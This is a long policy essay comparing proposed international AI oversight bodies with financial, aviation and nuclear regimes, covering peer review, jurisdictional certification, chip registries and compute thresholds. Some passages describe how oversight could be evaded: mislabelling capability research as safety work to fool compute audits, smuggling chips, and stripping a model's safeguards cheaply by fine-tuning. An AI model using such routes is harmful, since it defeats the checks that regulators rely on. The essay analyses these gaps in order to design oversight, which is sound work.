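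All the FSB's members meet in a plenary, which decides by consensus, as the IPCC does, so they usually have to accommodate a member that objects. They did this when they set rules on bank failure. Taxpayers had rescued large banks in 2008, and the G20 wanted shareholders and lenders to bear the losses next time. In 2015 the FSB agreed that the largest banks should have loss-absorbing capital and debt worth at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more) from 2019, and 18% from 2022. It gave banks from emerging economies, in practice China's, until 2025 and 2028 to meet those minimums.

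G20 leaders endorsed the standard, but no bank had to obey it until its own country acted. The US Federal Reserve adopted a rule in 2016 and the EU passed a law in 2019. The FSB has published a list of the banks concerned every year since 2011. The list is about the closest the FSB comes to dealing with individual companies, but national supervisors still set the requirements and inspect the books.

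FSB members also agree to review one another. A thematic review compares how all members apply one standard, while a country review examines a single member. For a country review, officials from other members send a questionnaire, discuss the answers with the country's authorities and draft a report. A committee then debates the draft, and the plenary approves it for publication. The country can reject the recommendations, but its officials will have to explain why to the same colleagues at later meetings.

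Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the FSB's list, still failed in March 2023. Swiss authorities had a plan to wind it down along the lines of the FSB's standards, but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. They also had to create a state guarantee for emergency loans by decree. In 2024, an FSB review of Switzerland recommended giving the Swiss bank supervisor stronger powers. More than two years later, a thematic review still found gaps in how members would provide temporary public funding to a failing bank (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

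The main difficulty is getting national authorities to do what they have agreed. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), announced a shift from developing policy to monitoring reforms and helping members carry them out in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2025). The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) made a similar point about the G20's plan to improve cross-border payments, where progress depends on national implementation and cooperation with private firms.

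An AI board could copy the peer reviews fairly cheaply. Reviewers could ask every member which official can demand access to a model before its release, and how soon a developer must report a serious incident. They could also ask to see what the regulator did the last time a test went badly. The answers would be easier to compare than the free-text reports companies submit under the G7's Hiroshima code. However, such a review could not establish whether a particular model was safe, just as an FSB country review does not establish whether a particular bank is solvent.

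### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards, mostly through regional partner bodies. These standards, the 40 Recommendations, are not legally binding. The FATF puts pressure on governments by publicly listing those that fall too far short. South Africa went through the whole process between 2021 and 2025:

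1. **Evaluation.** Officials from other countries compare a state's laws with the Recommendations, then visit to judge how well its system works in practice. South Africa's report, published in October 2021, found significant weaknesses under 20 of the 40 Recommendations and in all 11 areas of effectiveness.
2. **A year to improve.** A poor enough result sends the country to a review group. One trigger is receiving either of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 Recommendations. The country normally has a year to fix the worst problems before the group examines it. South Africa amended five statutes with a single law in December 2022.
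3. **Listing.** If serious gaps remain, the government makes a political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF's plenary adds the country to the "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. South Africa joined the list in February 2023 with 22 actions to complete.
4. **Monitoring.** The country reports its progress, usually three times a year, and the FATF publishes a summary of what it still has to do.
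5. **Removal or escalation.** Once the country has completed its plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are real. South Africa left the list in October 2025. A state that makes no progress can instead move to the "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with these states and, in the most serious cases, to restrict it.

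In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors. Many poor countries had gone through the process although they posed little risk to the international financial system.

The FATF imposes no fines and its standards are not legally binding, but its lists can still affect the cost of borrowing. A payment from a listed country means more paperwork and legal risk for a foreign bank, so some banks charge more for it or stop serving customers there. National law can add to this pressure. The EU, for instance, relies heavily on the FATF's lists when it decides which countries' customers European banks must check more closely.

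#### What listing achieves

Researchers disagree about how much money a listed country loses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP in emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. But listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as corruption. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of these to control for, and may still have missed some.

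In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records of payments between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. In *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. These studies measure different things, so they do not flatly conflict, but a designer should not count on a loss as large as 7.6% of GDP.

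The evidence that listing changes laws is better. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard, partly because of pressure from banks and investors. A government may act because it fears losing investment, even if the loss would have been small.

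The new laws may not change behaviour. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up companies without revealing their identities. They sent more than 7,000 emails to company-registration firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, which the FATF's standards require. Firms in small tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

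The United States has had little to fear from the list. In 2016 the FATF rated it non-compliant on the rule about identifying who really owns a company, but did not list it because its overall results were well above the threshold for review. Even if it had been listed, few banks could have avoided American customers.

An AI board with a similar list would face the same imbalance. If cloud companies and chip exporters ran extra checks on customers in listed countries, the United States would again have little to fear. The list could still discourage a small state from offering itself as a haven for developers who want to avoid regulation elsewhere.

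### From financial stability to technology stability

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, applied the financial model to AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They proposed a scientific panel, a body to help the United States and China negotiate something like arms control, and a "geotechnology stability board" to deal with disruptions that occurred despite the other two bodies' efforts.

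National regulators and standard-setting organisations would pool their expertise through the geotechnology board to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. The board would also work directly with the largest technology companies. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that these companies matter to geopolitical stability much as the largest banks matter to financial stability.

The comparison with financial regulation is weaker on measurement, because a bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with the losses it might suffer, but there is no accepted measure of geotechnology stability. The board would need to track something more specific, such as the number of serious AI incidents or how many hospitals and banks depend on the same model. It would also have to prevent the companies that take part in its work from weakening the rules that apply to them.

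Canada took up a similar idea three years later. In mid-September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, said that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. On 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries a few days earlier.

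| Body | Main task | Dealings with companies |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | Agrees standards and reviews members | Lists the most important banks, but leaves supervision to national authorities |
| Financial Action Task Force | Agrees standards and lists weak states | None directly; banks react to its lists |
| Geotechnology stability board (proposed) | Prevents and contains AI crises | Works with the largest technology companies |
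| Technology stability board (proposed) | Evaluates models before release | Tests their products |

Solomon's version goes well beyond the FSB, which does not test a bank's new products or decide whether the bank may sell them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies the company commissioned from outside experts, associates the FSB with managing emerging risks to global stability and promoting common standards. A board that evaluated models would need access to unreleased systems and someone to act on a bad result. If it left the response to national regulators, as the FSB does, a warning might have no effect in a country whose regulator cannot stop a release.

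Canada could keep more of the FSB's method by leaving the tests to AI safety institutes. The board would agree on what a test must cover and review whether each member's institute has enough staff and access to carry it out. It could also publish the cases where a government let a company release a model despite a bad result. This board would be less ambitious than the one Solomon described, but governments could set it up without first agreeing on who may block a release.

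#### What happened to the Canadian proposal

At the beginning of September, a White House official had already said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. On the day Solomon spoke to the G7, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight. At the same time, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

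Carney returned to the subject in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Canada's account of his meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping on 17 November, the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The next day Carney called the absence of such governance "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop frameworks for it. He suggested starting by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out that Canada's account names no coordinating body or timetable, and that press coverage of the suggestions did not identify who would organise the work.

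Monitoring and sharing lessons are much closer to what the FSB does than testing models before release. They would also be easier for China to accept, because it would not have to let foreigners examine an unreleased model. Canada may have lowered its ambitions, or Carney may have chosen a less contentious request for a summit in China. As of early December, Canada and its G7 partners do not appear to have announced a charter, founding members or a start date for the board. Britain was working on a separate AI safety pact for its coming G20 presidency, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

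### Many banks, few AI developers

Carsten Jung, of the British think tank IPPR, objects that frontier AI is concentrated in very few countries. Jung argues that cooperation was possible after 2008 partly because many countries had systemically important banks, meaning banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

The FSB's first list, published in November 2011, named 29 banks with headquarters in 12 countries. The government of each country could offer to restrain its own banks if the others did the same. But most members of an AI board would have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would be asking the United States and China for a concession they could not match.

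The best reply is that countries can also have a common interest because they depend on the same few suppliers. Fourteen of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions had no bank on the 2011 list, but they had good reason to take part because a bank failure in New York or London could cause a recession at home. Canada was one of the fourteen, and Carney, then governor of its central bank, became the FSB's chair in the month the list was published.

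After Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models became unavailable in June 2026, Carney compared the danger of relying on a few models with the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). An outage, a security flaw or a government order could affect users in dozens of countries at once. Their governments would want to know who had lost service, what still worked and whether attackers were exploiting the problem.

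In return, countries without frontier developers can report incidents that a developer's home government would not otherwise hear about. Together they also make up a large part of the market, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials or memory that AI chips depend on. The United States similarly needed foreign supervisors in 2008, because much of the trading that ruined the insurer AIG was run from London.

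This is a convincing case for a board that monitors risks, shares incident reports and prepares for outages, but a much less convincing case for one that decides whether a company may release a model. Canada could learn a great deal from the first kind of board and still have no say over an American release, unless Washington agreed to give it one or enough other members jointly threatened to close their markets.

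### The FSB's own work on frontier AI

The FSB has itself started to deal with frontier AI, mainly because of the threat to banks. In a letter to G20 finance ministers dated 28 August 2026, Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), Bailey told firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once and to make sure they could rebuild critical systems from scratch.

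Defending against these attacks can also cause problems. Software companies are issuing more security fixes, and a bank that installs them in a hurry may break something else. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that Bailey warned in his letter that this could happen if testing and recovery could not keep up.

Bailey also wrote in the letter that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and called safe release worldwide a priority. At the end of September he urged governments to do more testing of frontier models before launch, according to *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026). The FSB did not offer to do the testing, but said it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise, which are in finance.

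The FSB's most concrete product so far is a set of sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes the 12 practices in the draft. Four cover how an institution governs its use of AI, six cover the risks of developing and deploying it, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB delivered the final version to the G20 in October 2026, and Basar reports that safe adoption of AI will remain on its agenda in 2027.

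The United States helped produce these practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that Fed staff and the FSB's secretariat would use public comments to finish the report as an American contribution to the G20 (Bowman, 2026, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). She spoke less than two months before the White House official's remarks about new oversight bodies. Washington could support this work more easily because the FSB already existed and the practices concern how banks use AI, with no duties for the companies that build it.

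## Certifying states and inspecting developers

Peer review embarrasses a government, and being on the FATF's list also makes banks wary. A bad report has firmer consequences in civil aviation, where a state that oversees its airlines badly can lose routes abroad, and in nuclear energy, where a state that hides plutonium can face sanctions. Researchers have proposed versions of both systems for AI. The aviation version would examine governments and leave them to oversee the companies, while the nuclear version would eventually send international inspectors into data centres.

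### How aviation audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for international flights. Governments inspect planes and license pilots themselves, and ICAO audits the governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that the audits cover five areas of regulation, such as aviation law, and three of implementation, such as licensing. The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly.

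Thai airlines lost business after such a finding. In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's aviation authority was not checking airlines properly before certifying them. Within months, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which separately assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards, barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA kept its restriction until April 2025.

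Other governments decided how to respond to ICAO's findings, and ICAO itself grounded no airlines. Each government could be stricter than ICAO or take longer to lift its restrictions. The restrictions also affected well-run Thai airlines, which gave the whole industry a reason to want a better regulator.

A poor country may fail an audit because it lacks trained staff, so ICAO also offers help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

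### An International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would cover only civilian AI. It would use jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a state's regulation meets an international standard instead of certifying each company. In their sketch, a certified state would have to license three things.

| What needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main duties |
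|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | More than 10^24 operations in training | Tell the regulator in advance about methods, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated |
| AI companies | Training above a set amount of computation | Show good security and a record of following the rules |
| Data centres | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Account for every chip; turn away unlicensed projects; report frontier training |

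Auditors would check that the state had passed these rules and could enforce them. Certified states would then refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified states, even if the AI was only one component, deep in the supply chain. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified states.

In a stricter version, a state would need both trade measures in its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. Under this rule, a government would instead have to make an effort to avoid punishing the offender. Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others that found treaties are more likely to achieve their aims when trade or finance laws back them. But they warn that if one of a few large markets left, others might follow.

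#### From a failed audit to lost trade

Suppose a country called Norland passes the required licensing law and receives its certificate. (Norland and its figures are invented.) Two years later, auditors ask its regulator for the chip accounts of the country's largest data centre, which the regulator has never collected. The data centre's records show that a local company trained a model without a licence, using 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the threshold. The regulator has three engineers and no power to stop a training run.

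The organisation gives Norland six months to fix this. Parliament does nothing, and Norland loses its certificate. Other members do not need to vote on sanctions, because their laws already set the consequences. The company loses its sales in certified countries, which made up $500 million of its $800 million a year. A Norland carmaker that uses the model for driver assistance must replace it or lose its export markets too. An order for 10,000 new chips falls through because the exporting country can no longer approve it.

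A competent regulator would cost Norland perhaps $40 million a year. The carmaker, which broke no rule, now lobbies for such a regulator. After parliament funds it and the auditors return, trade resumes.

The threat, like the FATF's list, works better against a small state such as Norland than against the United States. If the United States failed the same audit, Britain and Japan would have to decide whether to cut off their own hospitals and banks from American models.

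Enforcing the import ban would also be harder than turning away a plane. A customs officer can see a car but not which model wrote its software, and a company can send a model abroad over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to improve. Norland might also challenge the ban under World Trade Organization rules. The rules allow exceptions for health and national security, but Norland could argue that its rivals were only protecting their own industries.

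The main advantage of this model is that it keeps secrets within each country. American officials, for example, would examine American developers, and international auditors would examine those officials. The organisation's staff would still learn something about how companies build frontier models, because they would need that knowledge to write good standards. A state that could not afford its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, but the state would still impose any penalties.

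Other governments may not trust a state to judge its own national champion. Hans Blix, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency for 16 years, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. A sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift would be less convincing than one from the lift company.

### How the nuclear agency counts material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, greatly extended these checks. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it,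 to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be subject to IAEA checks.

A state starts by declaring what it has and where. Inspectors then visit, compare the operator's records with what they find, and measure samples. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material. The basic sum is simple:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

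If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the inspectors find only 101 kg, they have to explain a gap of 9 kg.

The IAEA judges the size of a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon it wants to detect the loss of that amount, and they are shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly.

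| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Accounting alone is not enough at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also needs seals, cameras and frequent visits.

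Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board decides that the state has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto this.

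### An AI agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes an AI equivalent for each half of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would penalise states that refused.

The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes, which would agree on how to test models. Governments would turn these methods into common standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Remote monitoring of chips would come later, and inspectors would visit only the largest data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA also began modestly. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement under the NPT dates from the early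 1970s.

Under the chip agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The agreement would need few founding members, because many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

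The members would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Auditors would then check chips at random, and whoever was last responsible for a missing chip would have to account for it. Later chips could help to prove their location by answering a coded question while an auditor times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip 8,000 km further away than it should be would take at least 53 milliseconds longer to reply.

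Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could look as unequal as the NPT, with some states deciding what others may own. It could also antagonise China, though Belfield argues that American export controls already restrict sales there and that the agreement would at least set conditions for lifting them. China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first, and without it the agency could not reassure Washington about its main rival.

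| | International AI Organization | International AI Agency with a chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | ICAO and the FATF | IAEA and the NPT |
| Whom it examines | National regulators | National rules, companies and data centres |
| Who sees company secrets | Mainly the home regulator | International inspectors, within agreed limits |
| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products, and perhaps chips | Loss of advanced chips |

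Belfield places the two proposals on a spectrum. A board could begin by certifying regulators and add its own inspections of the few largest data centres.

### What an inspector could count

An AI inspector would need an equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium, meaning an amount of computing power that could produce a dangerous model. The figures below assume a chip similar to Nvidia's H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment. It would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

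| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, Trager and colleagues' threshold | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26, California's threshold | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

The largest of these runs needs a data centre that is hard to hide, but the smallest would fit in an ordinary commercial building. On these assumptions, the thresholds suggested by Trager and colleagues leave a gap, because a data centre with 900 chips would need no licence but could pass 10^24 operations in about 32 days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the data centre would have no duty to report it.

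An AI board would need timeliness goals too. With 100,000 chips, a developer could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months might arrive after the developer had finished the model and copied the weights. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Each doubling halves the time the largest site needs for a run of a given size, so continuous remote monitoring would keep up better than visits.

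Chips are easier to count than operations, and a random audit can be quite small. Suppose that a registry lists 3.2 million chips and that someone has diverted 32,000 of them, or 1%. If auditors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This assumes that the owner can neither predict which chips the auditors will choose nor borrow a replacement in time. An audit also covers only registered chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in about two months.

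Inspectors would have to look beyond a few famous developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies that rent out computing power would have to report as well.

#### What the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell by counting the chips in a data centre whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. Each company would sort its jobs into categories, such as serving customers and research to improve its models, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

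An audit of how a company uses its computing power could show whether it had kept a promise to slow down. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to make models more capable normally takes 66% of a company's computing power, and 20% during a slowdown. But a company could label that research as safety work, or do some of it on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not hold up against such evasion, and that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

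In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power and says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. This would be a useful trial of inspection, but Anthropic could end it at any time, whereas an international agency would need a right to continued access.

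### When training takes less computing power

All these methods work best if dangerous models need enormous training runs. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A board using California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them.

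IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change could bring more of its own models under regulation than theirs.

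The lower threshold makes an inspector's work much harder, because a developer could now cross it with 3,200 chips over 90 days instead of 32,000. If someone diverted that many of the 3.2 million registered chips, an audit of 300 would have only a 26% chance of finding one missing. Auditors would have to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter replied that it covers *most* of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may still have needed more computing power. The correction is fair, but it should reassure a board only a little. If methods keep improving, other developers will be able to match today's strongest models with smaller runs, perhaps at sites that nobody inspects.

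A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators would have to oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the board's workload manageable, but the board would also have reason to lower it to cover efficient models, and no single threshold would achieve both aims.

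A single figure for computation also does not show how developers used it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They later scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, because the company had improved them through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. A limit on the first stage alone would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

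*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators combine thresholds with other measures. A board could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must register, and tests of the finished model to decide which rules apply. Inspectors would still need to know where the large clusters are, but they could not assume a model was safe because its training run was small.

### Models that anyone can download

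Publishing a model's weights causes a different problem. Even if the developer trained the model in a licensed data centre and reported every chip, a user in any country can run it once the weights are public, without repeating the training. Smaller models can run on a home computer. A state that the chip agreement had cut off could download a model it could not have built.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised an OpenAI model's safeguards by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI kept that model closed and sold retraining as a service, so it could refuse a suspicious customer, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do. Neither a chip registry nor a training threshold would detect retraining on such a small scale.

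Gomes favours building safeguards into chips over banning open models. Open models are one of the few ways a country without large data centres can build its own AI services, and a ban might push users towards unsupervised suppliers. The safeguards could record large jobs or limit unapproved ones, and an international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system. They would take years to have much effect because chips already in use lack them.

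A board's last good chance to intervene is before a developer publishes a model's weights. The board could require the developer to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. To do this, the board would need the right to test models and delay their release, which neither an aviation-style audit nor a chip count would provide.

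### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI", but Hatz argues that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Belfield answers three common objections.

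#### Software cannot be weighed

Belfield accepts that inspectors cannot weigh an AI model or find it with a radiation detector, but argues that they can see the expensive chips, large buildings and heavy electricity use that training a frontier model requires. Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, thinks that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in time.

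The reply is convincing for a training run that fills a large data centre, but much less so for one that needs a few thousand chips, and it does not apply to copying a finished model. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals depend on large runs, and says they would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms are already improving significantly.

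#### Governments disagree about the danger

AI has had no event like Hiroshima, which showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do, and governments still disagree about how dangerous AI could become. In 2024, Belfield saw considerable agreement among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expected tests of new models to provide the missing evidence. More evidence has emerged since, but by late 2026 it had not persuaded the US government to accept a new oversight body.

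Agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons did not produce agreement on how to control them. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

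The United States and China may one day have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller states and terrorists. But the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the inspections that its other members must accept. An AI treaty based on the same bargain would exempt the two countries with most of the frontier developers. It might prevent new developers from emerging in other countries, but it would not make the existing ones safer.

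#### The agency has failed before

Critics point to three countries. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, and the secret work was in other buildings. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, but the agency's Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006.

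Belfield replies that most assessments judge the IAEA a success overall, both at building agreement on standards and at detecting violations. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in states that accept it. An AI agency should have similar rights from the start, because a developer with something to hide would not use the data centre it had declared.

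North Korea exposed a different weakness: detection deters a state only if a large enough penalty is likely to follow. In 1992, the agency's inspectors found that their samples did not match what the country had said about its plutonium, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council the following year. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would be even weaker, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the veto by letting suppliers cut off exports, and Trager and colleagues' proposal does so by writing the penalty into each member's trade law in advance. Both methods could work against a country that needs foreign chips or customers, but neither proposal includes a convincing penalty for the United States.

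## Deciding who belongs and how votes are counted

No board could easily punish the United States, so a board could restrain the leading developers only if the United States, and probably China, agreed to join. Each government would want to know who the other members were and whether they could outvote it. In 2026, companies and governments backed three kinds of membership.

| Membership | Who backed it in 2026 | Main attraction | Main weakness |
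|---|---|---|---|
| Allies of the United States | Heads of AI companies at the June G7 summit; the G7, through its "trusted partners" plan | Members can share secrets and control much of the chip supply | No hold over Chinese developers |
| A club that includes China | OpenAI in May; Britain, through the G20 | Covers most frontier developers | Rivals have to show each other their weaknesses |
| Every state | Signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call; China, which also promotes its own organisation | Every affected country has a say | Slow, and Washington opposes new bodies |

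### A club of allies

At the G7 summit in June 2026, heads of AI companies asked for a coalition led by the United States. OpenAI called on Washington on 21 September to lead an international effort to coordinate AI standards, Ruberry reported. The G7's plan for "trusted partners" is also based on the idea that governments should cooperate most closely with those they already trust.

The best argument for such a club is that its members can share information they would never show a rival. If American testers found a way to make a model design a dangerous virus, they could give their British counterparts the full details, including the prompts that worked. Allies also control much of the supply chain for AI chips. When the United States launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025, it brought in Australia, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates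 and the United Kingdom. These countries are home to most of the main suppliers outside Taiwan, so together their governments could cut off a developer that ignored the club's rules.

The rules would not bind China, however. Members could deny Chinese developers chips, but they could not inspect Chinese data centres or insist on testing a model before its release. Chinese companies such as Z.ai also publish their models' weights, so anyone in a member country could download a model that had never passed the club's tests. Members would also hesitate to slow their own companies if Chinese ones did not slow down too. A club of allies therefore suits work that does not depend on a rival's restraint, such as testing, incident warnings and protecting weights from theft.

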